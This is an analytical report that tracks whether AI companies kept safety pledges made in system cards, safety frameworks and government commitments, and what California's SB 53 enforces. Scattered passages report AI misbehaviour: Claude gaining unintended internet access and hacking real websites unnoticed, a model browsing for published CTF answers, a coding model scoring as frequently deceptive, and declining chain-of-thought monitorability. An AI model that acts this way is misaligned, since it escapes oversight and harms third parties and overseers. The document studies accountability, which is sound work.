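RSP 3.0 is a mixed case. Anthropic announced the change before the pause commitment forced it to stop, and even some harsh critics gave it credit for that. The grey zone is a real reason to doubt that the old thresholds would have worked as intended. But the concern about competitors was not new in 2026, and the old policy already had an exception for it. The Roadmap may be a better way to get safety work done, but it doesn't replace a promise to stop. Anthropic openly dropped that promise, but it had let people rely on the promise for more than two years without correcting their impression of how binding it was.

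Anthropic's follow-through was worst on the alignment goal. It had a fair reason to stop the routine data checks, but it announced the retirement after the deadline, did not explain the missing red-teaming and set no new goal beyond the minimum promise about the Constitution. RSP 3.0 required each Risk Report to discuss changes to the Roadmap and any goals Anthropic had missed. Anthropic could use the next report to say how much of the planned red-teaming it left undone and why.

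## What became of other studies, safeguards and monitoring announced in system cards?

Anthropic logs its progress on the Roadmap, but most pledges in system cards have no public log. When a company writes that it will build a better test or fix a weakness, readers have to search its later documents to find out what happened.

The table below shows what became of 19 such pledges from 2025 and 2026. Twelve come from three OpenAI cards: the *Deep research system card*, for a tool that browses the web and writes long reports; the GPT-5 card; and the *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). One comes from Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview. The other six come from safety frameworks and blog posts, including OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) and an OpenAI post explaining what went wrong with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. The table includes frameworks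 because companies use system cards to report how they applied them.

The table includes a pledge if a later document bears on it, if critics accuse the company of breaking it, or if it shows why some pledges are hard to check. The first criterion favours pledges that leave a public record, and the second favours failures. OpenAI accounts for 15 of the 19 rows and Meta for none. The table therefore can't show how often companies keep their pledges or which company does so most often. The accounts of the disputes over GPT-5.3-Codex, Google and xAI come from Model Republic. Its article presents the findings of the Midas Project, which looks for violations, but also gives each company's defence.

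| Company and document | Pledge | Kind | Later evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, deep research card | "Constructing a realistic cyber operations range" | Study | The GPT-5 card has results from five scenarios | Kept |
| OpenAI, deep research card | "building new fully uncontaminated evals" | Study | The GPT-5 card has a new, unpublished biology test | Kept |
| OpenAI, deep research card | "blocking the model from accessing sites that contain evaluation answers" | Study | OpenAI described a blocklist in the GPT-5 card | Kept |
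| OpenAI, deep research card | "Expanding our CTF library" of hacking puzzles | Study | OpenAI gave the size as "over 100" both before and after | Cannot be told |
| OpenAI, deep research card | "actively working to reconsider our approach to persuasion" | Study | OpenAI took persuasion out of its framework | Kept in part |
| OpenAI, post on sycophancy | "integrating sycophancy evaluations" into its release process | Study | The GPT-5 card has two kinds of measurement | Kept |
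| OpenAI, framework update | "working to develop" tests for five less understood risks | Study | Results on one risk, but no robust test for another by February 2026 | Kept in part |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 card | "We plan to stop publishing this older set" | Study | The GPT-5.1 card has only the harder set | Kept |
| Google, safety framework | Evaluate updates that bring "a material increase in performance" | Study | Google said it had tested the new Deep Think | Cannot be told |
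| OpenAI, deep research card, first version | Keep the model out of the API while reconsidering persuasion | Safeguard | OpenAI withdrew the sentence | Changed openly |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 card | "improvements in all categories" of forbidden content | Safeguard | The next fast model did better in all of them | Kept |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 card | "We will follow up with a fix" for how GPT-5 ranks instructions | Safeguard | The GPT-5.1 card has no results on this | Cannot be told |
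| OpenAI, GPT-5 card | Keep chains of thought "as monitorable as possible" | Safeguard | GPT-5 improved on o3, but Astra was worse than its predecessor | Cannot be told |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Guard against misalignment in models rated High for cybersecurity | Safeguard | GPT-5.3-Codex had weaker measures | Kept in part, on the likelier reading |
| xAI, safety framework | Deploy no model that lies more than 50% of the time on a set test | Safeguard | xAI released a model that scored 71.9% | Not kept |
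| Anthropic, RSP | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Safeguard | Filters were off for contractors' chats for about eleven months | Kept in part |
| OpenAI, deep research card | "targeted investigations of suspected abuses relating to Influence Operations" | Monitoring | OpenAI exposed a Russian campaign in August 2026 | Kept |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.1 card | "continue to investigate the mental health performance of this model" | Monitoring | The work is internal, and OpenAI did not promise to publish it | Cannot be told |
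| Anthropic, Mythos Preview card | Keep monitoring the model's contribution to AI research | Monitoring | The August 2026 Risk Report has new test scores | Kept so far |

Pledges to run studies tend to be the easiest to check, because a company that builds a new test usually reports the results in its next system card. Safeguards are harder to check, since an outsider needs measurements from before and after the change, and the company usually decides whether to publish them. Monitoring is the hardest to check because it happens inside the company and may find nothing worth publishing.

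### Better tests

OpenAI kept a simple pledge to replace one of its safety test sets. The old set checked whether a model would produce hateful, illegal or otherwise forbidden content. Recent models scored almost perfectly on it, so it could no longer show small differences in safety between them. By August 2025, OpenAI had a harder set, the Production Benchmarks, made of longer conversations that resemble real ones. It published GPT-5's results on both sets and said it would drop the older one "in the near future". Three months later, in the GPT-5.1 card, it reported results only on the harder set.

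Switching tests took OpenAI little work, since it had already built the replacement. But the new test made its models look worse, which suggests that OpenAI cared about more than appearances. The fast GPT-5 model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and exploitative sexual content, though OpenAI's researchers judged the sexual content to be low severity. The main drawback of the switch is that readers can't compare the new scores with those in older cards.

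OpenAI also kept the promise to test for sycophancy that it made in May 2025, after withdrawing the GPT-4o update. Three months later, it published results for GPT-5. On fixed conversations, the fast model's sycophancy score was 0.052, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o. In early trials with real users, sycophantic replies fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. The GPT-5.1 card has no sycophancy results, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI tested that model. The omission doesn't break the promise, because OpenAI had promised to run such tests, not to publish them every time.

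The deep research card has the most detailed study pledges, because the tool had exposed a problem with OpenAI's existing tests. OpenAI measured hacking ability with "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden string of text. Deep research could browse the web and sometimes found published solutions. When OpenAI excluded those attempts, the tool's success rate fell from 56.8% to 39% on college-level puzzles and from 29.6% to 17.7% on professional ones.

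OpenAI responded that it planned to block websites that contained the answers, write tests whose answers were not online, add more puzzles and build a "cyber range", a simulated network on which a model has to carry out an attack from start to finish. Six months later, it reported in the GPT-5 card that it had done most of this. It had a list of blocked sites and a classifier that flagged cheating, and staff reviewed every flagged attempt.

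It also had a new biology test. Scientists with PhDs wrote up 52 laboratory procedures they had used themselves and added three questions about realistic mistakes to each. Twelve other experts took the test, which gave OpenAI a human score to compare its models with.

By then OpenAI had used the cyber range for earlier releases, and for GPT-5 it expanded the range from two scenarios to five. The main reasoning model solved none of them without hints. OpenAI had promised a realistic range and tests within it, and it delivered both. A strict auditor might still object that all three new scenarios were in the easier of its two difficulty classes, although OpenAI had said the range would help to show whether models could run ransomware operations or steal intellectual property.

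The puzzle library is the exception. OpenAI described it as "over 100" puzzles in both cards, which would be true of 101 or 500.

### Persuasion and the deep research API

OpenAI published the deep research system card on 25 February 2025, the same day Willison (2025) noted that the tool had become available to subscribers paying $20 a month. At the time, persuasion was one of the four severe risks in OpenAI's framework. In one test, people compared the models' arguments with replies that had changed someone's mind on a Reddit forum, and the models' arguments had roughly an 80–90% chance of getting the higher rating.

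OpenAI doubted that such tests measured the real danger. An influence campaign also depends on how its operators personalize messages, how widely they spread them and how often people see them. OpenAI wrote that it was reconsidering its approach in order to assess these risks better.

Seven weeks later, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. It said it would handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research institute, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators, or as part of its usage rules, instead of as a core risk.

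OpenAI reconsidered its approach, but it is less clear that it achieved its stated aim of finding a better way to assess persuasion. It announced no new test in April, and the part of the GPT-5 card about severe risks includes no persuasion test, although a Microsoft team that tested GPT-5 for OpenAI did examine persuasion. "Kept in part" therefore seems right.

OpenAI's framework now covers only risks that meet five criteria, including that the risk be measurable. OpenAI did not say which criteria persuasion failed to meet. If persuasion was too hard to measure, that would be a reason to do the research OpenAI had said it was working on.

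The first version of the card also contained a more concrete statement. According to All Global News' *Why OpenAI Isn't Releasing Deep Research via API*, OpenAI wrote that while it reconsidered persuasion, "we are only deploying this model in ChatGPT, and not the API", which developers use to build OpenAI's models into their own products. All Global News is a weak source, but TechCrunch's *Why OpenAI isn't bringing deep research to its API just yet* supports its account. TechCrunch later updated the article with OpenAI's explanation that it had worded the card incorrectly and that its work on persuasion was unrelated to the API decision.

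OpenAI later put deep research in the API. *Deep research in the API, webhooks, and web search with o3*, a post by nikunj on OpenAI's developer forum, announced the release, and the version name on OpenAI's *o3-deep-research* page includes the date 26 June 2025. OpenAI had announced its decision on persuasion by then, so it would arguably have kept even the original promise.

"Changed openly" is a generous verdict, because OpenAI explained the change to a news outlet but apparently not in the card. The current web version, OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), has no notice that the sentence was removed. OpenAI dates the page 25 February, but it includes a table of danger thresholds that seems to come from the April framework.

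### Fixes after release

When OpenAI released GPT-5 with the faults that its harder test had revealed, it promised improvements in every category of forbidden content, especially hate speech and exploitative sexual content. It made this promise while discussing the fast model. Three months later, OpenAI reported that the fast version of GPT-5.1 did better than the mid-August version of GPT-5 in every category it tested. If the promise was about the fast model, OpenAI kept it.

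But the slower reasoning model got slightly worse in the same areas (harassment, hateful language and sexual content). OpenAI wrote that it was "working on further improvements for these categories", nearly the same pledge it had just kept. A company can keep each promise for years while the same kind of fault appears in another model, so readers need results for every model the company offers, not only the one it promised to fix.

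The GPT-5.1 card doesn't show what happened to the other fix, which was meant to make the fast model better at following developers' instructions over those of a malicious user. The card is much shorter than the one for GPT-5, and OpenAI left out that test. OpenAI may well have fixed the fault. A developer could try to find out by attacking the model, but would have no reliable earlier score to compare the result with.

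OpenAI has published a good deal of evidence relevant to its commitment to keep chains of thought "as monitorable as possible". In April 2026, more than eight months after GPT-5's release, it added a chapter to GPT-5's system card with results from 13 tests of whether a monitor could detect important facts about a model's behaviour. A monitor did much better when it could read the model's reasoning than when it saw only the model's actions, and GPT-5's reasoning was more informative than that of o3, the model before it. In September, however, OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor.

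That looks like a broken promise, but the words "as possible" make it hard to confirm. An outsider can see that monitoring got harder, but not whether OpenAI could have prevented it. OpenAI could reply that Astra's reasoning was as easy to monitor as anyone could have made it, given how capable the model is. A promise not to fall below GPT-5's score would have been easier to judge, but riskier for OpenAI to make.

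### Three disputed rules

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made a promise that anyone could check. In August 2025 it published a safety framework with a limit based on MASK, a test of whether a model lies. It would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time. A week later, according to Model Republic, it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that scored 71.9%.

xAI's defence was that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. This isn't absurd, since people are less likely to ask such a model for its opinions than for a working program. Model Republic replies that the limit was meant to reduce the risk of losing control of a model, and that this risk is arguably greater when a model acts on its own, as coding models often do. A coding model that lies about what it has done could also cause a lot of trouble.

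The timing also weakens xAI's case. xAI published the limit one week before the release, when it probably knew, or could easily have found out, how the new model scored. If it thought coding models should be exempt, it could have written that into the framework, so the fairest verdict is "not kept."

xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. Model Republic calls this an "honesty rate" but places it just below the limit, so it presumably means the share of lies. A score that close could mean that the limit pushed xAI to make the model more honest, or that the company worked on the model only until it passed.

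The dispute over OpenAI is harder to settle. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High for cybersecurity. Its framework distinguishes misuse safeguards, which stop people from using a model to do harm, from misalignment safeguards, which protect against harm a model does without being directed to. In the threshold table on the deep research page, OpenAI lists both for a model rated High for cybersecurity. The misalignment safeguards apply to "large-scale internal deployment", so the dispute is mainly about how OpenAI protected itself while its own staff used the model.

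In the introduction to its safety report, OpenAI said it was activating the safeguards that went with the rating. On page 29, it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. Model Republic reports that OpenAI defended itself by saying the framework was ambiguous. OpenAI said it had meant to require misalignment safeguards only when a model could also act alone for long periods, which it calls long-range autonomy. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

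Some evidence favors OpenAI. In the same table, it says the danger includes a model "compromising OpenAI infrastructure via long-range autonomy". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, says misalignment safeguards are "probably" required for internal use, so at least one careful reader was unsure what the rule meant.

Still, the phrase about autonomy is in the description of the danger, not in the list of required safeguards. It explains why OpenAI wanted the rule, and most readers would not take it as a further condition. OpenAI also said it had no robust way to measure long-range autonomy. If the safeguards depend on an ability that nobody can measure reliably, the rule may never take effect, even for a dangerous model.

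In April 2025, OpenAI listed five risks for which it was developing tests, including long-range autonomy and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). It made progress on sandbagging and published results from Apollo Research in the GPT-5 card. But ten months after the announcement, it still lacked a good test for autonomy, and it used the uncertainty about autonomy to defend a weaker safeguard. It would have been safer to assume that a model is capable of long-range autonomy until a test shows otherwise.

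"Kept in part" fits because OpenAI took some measures and openly discussed whether they were enough. It was stricter with Astra in September, when it paused internal work that did not comply with its safeguards. By then it had concluded that the model had the hacking ability and could act alone, so we can't tell from the pause whether OpenAI has changed how it reads the rule.

Google's case depends on testing that nobody outside the company has seen. On 12 February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on reasoning. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance", and a gain of this size seems to qualify, although the comparison isn't quite fair because a mode that reasons for longer should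 do better.

When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. If the second answer is right, Google followed its rule. The first is harder to defend, given what the Gemini 3.1 Pro card suggested about a new model. Without a date or results for the additional tests, the verdict is "cannot be told".

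### Monitoring after release

OpenAI's pledge to investigate influence operations is unusual among monitoring pledges because the work sometimes produces publishable findings. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (OpenAI, August 2026) describes accounts the company banned for promoting a supposed expert institute in Israel. Their operators had copied and misattributed academic work and built an index of national "sovereignty" that made Russia look good. OpenAI thought they had reached fairly small audiences.

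This shows that OpenAI was still investigating such campaigns 18 months after the deep research card, but not how many it missed. OpenAI had been publishing reports of this kind since at least May 2024, so it would probably have continued without the pledge.

In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic said it intended to keep monitoring how much the model contributed to AI research. Readers can look for the results in the company's regular Risk Reports.

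The August report gives both Mythos models' scores on CoBench, a test of finding root causes. According to thezvi, Mythos Preview scored 54.8% and the later Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, both below the unreleased model. The test seems to measure something narrower than general ability, since Anthropic considered Mythos 5 its most capable model when it was released. It also measures what a model could contribute to research rather than what it has contributed. But Anthropic did go back and run the test. In the Opus 4.6 card in February, it had written only that it "may build more tasks" to test long projects, so with CoBench it seems to have done more than it promised.

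A company can also truthfully say that its monitoring "continues" while that monitoring misses serious incidents. In the August report, Anthropic argued that its monitoring would probably catch a seriously misbehaving model. thezvi was unconvinced, because in one set of tests Claude had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three cases. Anthropic did not notice until it reviewed its old records, which it did only after a similar problem at OpenAI.

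Anthropic had promised to keep its protections at least as strong as ASL-3, which include filters that block help with biological weapons. In August, the company disclosed that those filters had been off for conversations with contractors for about eleven months, the longest of the failures it reported that month. The Next Web put the number of chats at 133 million.

Contractors are a smaller group than the public, and Anthropic or its suppliers presumably know who they are, so the danger was probably lower than if the filters had been off for everyone. The verdict is therefore "kept in part" rather than "not kept". But eleven months is a long time for a company to fail to notice, or fail to fix, the absence of one of its most important protections. Outside testers could not have found the gap by trying the public version of Claude, so they would have had to rely on Anthropic to tell them.

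## How well do companies keep their wider public safety commitments?

Researchers found public evidence for only about half of what 16 AI companies had promised the White House since 2023. Most of the companies that promised safety frameworks at a 2024 summit in Seoul had not fully kept that promise by the deadline. These commitments are broader than the pledges in system cards, and they cover companies such as Meta, Apple and Mistral as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. Researchers' scorecards mostly measure what a company discloses or how good its current safety work looks, which is not quite the same as whether it kept its commitments.

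### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models by attacking them, to protect model weights from theft and to report publicly on what their models can and can't do.

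Much of the text of the voluntary White House commitments, such as "protecting children", is too general to mark as kept or broken. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each tied to a phrase in the original. Two of the researchers independently scored all 16 companies on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

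The 16 companies scored 52% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, had the six highest scores, averaging 74%, while the other ten companies averaged about 40%. Some of those ten barely develop their own models, so a promise to guard model weights was a poor fit for them.

| Commitment | Average score |
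|---|---|
| Watermarking and tracing AI-made content | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Model-weight security | 17% |

The last figure depends on Palantir's score. Wang and colleagues report an average of 17% in their abstract, but Palantir has full marks for weight security in their detailed table, which would raise the average to 23%.

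Public reporting is the commitment closest to system cards. All 16 companies got the point for reporting what their models can do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) got the point for reporting safety evaluations.

### What a score of zero means

A zero means that the researchers found too little public evidence, so a company could have acted on a commitment and still scored zero if it published nothing relevant or too little detail. Only the public reporting commitment required companies to publish anything. Wang and colleagues defend their rule on the grounds that the companies made these promises publicly and say they support transparency. The rule also lets each company control its own score by deciding what to disclose.

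This probably makes the scores lower than the companies' real compliance, especially on security, where companies can have good reasons not to disclose what they do. OpenAI lost a point for showing no programme to detect insider threats, but it may well have one. Under the seven outcome codes, that point and many of the other zeros would be coded "cannot be told". A company that promised to report publicly breaks that promise if it publishes nothing, so the 64% average for public reporting is better evidence about follow-through than the overall 52%.

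Other scoring rules raise the scores. Companies that make no audio or image models received the watermarking points automatically, which helps explain the 92%. The researchers also gave credit for a constructive step even if the company did something else that worked against it. Meta got the child-protection point for working with two child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The true figure could therefore be higher or lower than 52%.

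Verdicts on the companies' bug bounties depend heavily on the test used. The companies promised to reward outsiders for reporting weaknesses in their AI systems, including unsafe behaviour. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported the view of Zach Stein-Perlman, who created AI Lab Watch, a year after the first companies signed. He said that OpenAI's bounty programme excluded problems with its models and that those of Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, but he thought the promise was so vague that even such a programme arguably complied. Wang and colleagues, whose evidence extends a few months later, gave OpenAI and Microsoft full marks for this commitment, and Google and Meta half marks.

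The companies had also promised to pay attention to whether a model could copy itself. Transformer reported that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for this. Meta replied that it tested its models for autonomous hacking, which could be a first step towards self-replication. Testing for hacking is sensible, but the commitment was about self-replication itself.

### The Seoul commitments

The promise companies made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 is easier to check, because it involved a document and a deadline. Sixteen companies told the British and South Korean governments that they would publish frameworks for severe risks. The deadline was the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

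The Midas Project (2025) graded all 16 soon after the 10 February deadline. It found that ten, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every component of the promise. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F. The group considered the risk thresholds vague even at companies that had published a framework, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

These grades reflect both whether a company published a framework and how good the framework was. Publication is the better measure of follow-through, because a company can keep its promise with a poor document. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies with published frameworks. All of them except Magic and Nvidia were among the original 16 signatories.

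### Grades for present practice

The most recent broad scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from public documents, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Each expert decided how much weight to give the 37 indicators. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area and then averaged the six area grades.

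| Company | Overall, summer 2026 | Overall, winter 2025 | Safety framework, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | D | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D | F |
| Mistral | F | Not graded | F |

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached danger thresholds. Anthropic did this in RSP 3.0, and one reviewer wrote that its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". OpenAI's framework now lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors, and reviewers thought that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.

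The companies say publicly that a pause should be collective. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development. Google DeepMind's chief executive also expressed support for a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, however, their proposals would apply only if several well-resourced companies in different countries stopped together under terms that each could verify, and none of the companies offered to pause first. This position is consistent with Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its policy, but it differs from what these companies had promised before.

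Axios points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. A panel with other views might have given higher grades. The finding about the pause pledges depends much less on who the reviewers were, because anyone can check it by comparing old and new versions of the frameworks.

Comparing versions in this way checks the same promise at two dates, but most of the index doesn't make this comparison. For risk assessment, for example, the institute says it looks at the assessments companies have carried out, not at their stated commitments. This is a reasonable way to judge how safe a company's practices are, but a company can score well after breaking a promise or badly without having made one. Anthropic still has the best grade for its safety framework, even after dropping the commitment to pause.

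Changes in the grades don't solve this problem. OpenAI may have fallen from C+ to C because it did less, because the experts expected more, or because the two new indicators (on safety incidents and military use) lowered its grade. The institute also added an expert to the panel. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it and often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice.

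The White House study has a related gap. The researchers looked for anything a company had done since the start of 2023, but the first companies didn't sign until July of that year, so a company could earn a point for something it was already doing. To show that the commitments changed anything, the researchers would have needed to score companies before and after they signed. They recommend that companies publish a progress report about six months after making such a commitment, partly to show whether it changed what they did.

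Mistral and Z.ai, which both signed the Seoul promise (Z.ai as Zhipu.ai), had still not published a framework when the institute stopped collecting evidence for the index, almost 16 months after the deadline. "Not kept" is the right verdict for both. Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes companies whose models anyone can download, because their customers choose the safety controls. That might have been a good reason not to sign, but it doesn't explain why Mistral signed and then didn't publish a framework.

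### Late and missing documents

Four other documents appeared late or seem to have been missing for a time. Each has a fairly clear due date from which to measure the company's delay.

| Document | Due | Published | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro | At release, 25 March 2025 | By 18 April 2025 | Kept late |
| OpenAI's deep research system card | At release | Weeks later, on 25 February 2025 | Kept late |
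| xAI's safety framework | February 2025 | Full version in August 2025 | Kept late |
| Google's card for the model behind its new Deep Think | At release, 12 February 2026 | About a week later | Kept late, if Deep Think ran on the new model |

Google's delay in publishing a safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro drew the most criticism. Under the White House commitments, Google had promised to publish reports, including safety evaluations, for all major public releases of models more powerful than the existing frontier. It had made similar promises to the G7 and in Seoul. PauseAI, a campaign group, says in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* that Google made the model free for anyone to use on 25 March 2025 without publishing any information about safety testing.

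Google gave two explanations for the delay. On 2 April, a spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report and model cards were "forthcoming". A day later, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that there was no card yet because the release was "experimental". There was still no card on 9 April, when *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) described the delay as an apparent violation of Google's promises. By 18 April the company had published a technical report, but experts said it had few safety details, according to Gülen (2025).

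The White House wording that Nolan and Kahn quote sets no deadline for a report, so Google could argue that it was never late. But the report was supposed to include the tests used to judge whether the model was fit for release, so it makes most sense for readers to have it at release. The "experimental" label is a weak defence for a model that anyone could use. If the label were enough, a company could decide for itself when its promise took effect, much as Anthropic could with the undefined phrase "publicly deploy" in the dispute over Mythos Preview.

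A better argument for allowing a short delay is that a strict launch-day rule might lead staff to rush the tests or the writing. A company could address that concern by publishing a brief summary of its results on launch day and the full report a few weeks later.

The criticism continued after the report came out. In August 2025, British lawmakers wrote that the delay was a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). They also complained that the model card was minimal and said nothing substantial about outside evaluations, and that Google would not confirm whether the UK AI Security Institute had taken part in testing. Google DeepMind replied that it stood by its testing and reporting and was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones. Companies had agreed in Seoul to explain how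 outsiders such as governments are involved in assessing risks, "if at all", and Google could easily have told the lawmakers whether the institute had taken part.

OpenAI's case is milder. Nolan and Kahn report that it released deep research weeks before publishing the system card. OpenAI published the card when it widened access for subscribers, so it may have regarded the earlier release as limited. Even so, the first customers used the tool without a public account of its risks.

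xAI met its February 2025 deadline only with a draft that consisted largely of placeholders, as Model Republic reports. The full framework followed six months later. A delay like this could now be a legal matter, since California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a framework since January 2026.

For its Deep Think update, Google first relied on its tests of the older model. About a week after the update, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reported a full evaluation of the new model "focusing on Deep Think mode", which found the model below all of the company's critical danger levels.

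The card supports Google's second answer, because it shows that the company tested Deep Think thoroughly at some point. *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms* (Swagath, 2026) describes the updated Deep Think as the technical foundation for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is further evidence that users had the new model before its card existed. The new model was more capable in ways that matter for safety. On a set of AI research tasks, it scored 1.27 times the human baseline in Deep Think mode, compared with 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. It also solved three tests of situational awareness almost every time, which no other model had done consistently.

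Google had already published a separate card for an earlier version of the mode, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), so it had a precedent. A week's delay did little harm in itself, because the results were reassuring. But Google dated the newer card only by month and does not say when it ran the tests, so outsiders can't tell whether it finished them before the update.

### Who keeps track now

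For a while, the best public list of what AI companies had promised was AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' commitments*, where Stein-Perlman wrote, "I intend to keep it up to date." The site was last updated on 15 September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, and Stein-Perlman's other site, AISafetyClaims.org, was last updated two weeks earlier. By the standard applied to the companies, that intention has lapsed too, though keeping the list current is a lot to ask of one independent researcher. The list covers nothing from the past year.

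Several organisations now do parts of the job:

- The Midas Project records changes to companies' safety policies, and apparent violations of them, on a site called Watchtower.
- METR keeps a list of published frameworks, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which also names companies that signed the Seoul commitments but have not published one.
- SaferAI, a non-profit that specializes in risk management, rates the frameworks themselves and updated its ratings in July 2026.
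- The Future of Life Institute produces its index twice a year.

Watchtower is probably the most useful of these for checking follow-through, because it compares what a company said with what it did later. But like other lists of violations, it doesn't count the promises that companies kept. Companies could supply some of this information themselves. Wang and colleagues praise a page where Anthropic listed its voluntary commitments and what it had done about each, but they caution that this doesn't prove the actions were sufficient. Nobody appears to have taken over the job of listing every company's promises and checking each one when it comes due.

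## Can the law hold a company to what it said it would do?

The law can hold a company to some of its safety promises, mainly the rules in its published safety framework, but rarely to a research plan in a system card. If a company announces a study and never does it, most of the laws below apply only if the announcement was misleading. It usually wasn't if the company intended to do the study at the time.

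### What SB 53 covers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives legal weight to promises that companies used to make voluntarily. It covers developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including danger thresholds, safeguards and outside assessment. The law does not specify the thresholds or how strong the safeguards should be.

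A company that breaks a rule in its own framework can therefore face a penalty, even if no law required the rule. The company may still change the rule, but if the change is material, SB 53 requires it to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

SB 53 doesn't require a company to announce future research, or to finish research it has announced. A company that releases a new frontier model must publish a transparency report, which can be part of the system card. The report summarises work the company has already done, including its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators and anything else it did to follow its framework.

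A research plan could still fall under the ban on "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk and how the company manages it. OpenAI's plan to share more about its approach to monitoring Astra, for example, is probably close enough to catastrophic risk for the ban to apply. But the statement was false only if OpenAI had no such plan when it published the card. Abandoning the plan six months later would not make the statement false. The ban also exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

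A weaker pledge may therefore carry more legal risk than a stronger one. For example, Anthropic's remark that it was "actively pursuing remedies" for Mythos 5.1's biology advice is a weaker pledge than "we intend to", but it describes the present, so it could have been false on the day Anthropic wrote it.

Many pledges concern subjects that SB 53 doesn't cover. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping to make weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping control. Emotional reliance on ChatGPT and the way GPT-5 ranks its instructions don't qualify. The compute threshold is another limit, since a developer could build a dangerous model with less computing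 power. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions by 1 January 2027.

SB 53 is clearer than Anthropic's own policy on one disputed term. RSP 3.0 never defined "publicly deploy", but under SB 53 a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. If Claude Mythos Preview exceeded the compute threshold, Anthropic may have owed a transparency report when it first gave partners access, though it could argue that the early access was mainly for evaluation.

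California can also get information that outsiders can't. Large developers must regularly send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The law also protects employees who manage the most serious risks if they report a violation to the Attorney General. These reports could show whether a company kept some of the pledges that outsiders have to code as "cannot be told", but the public might never learn the answer because the reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

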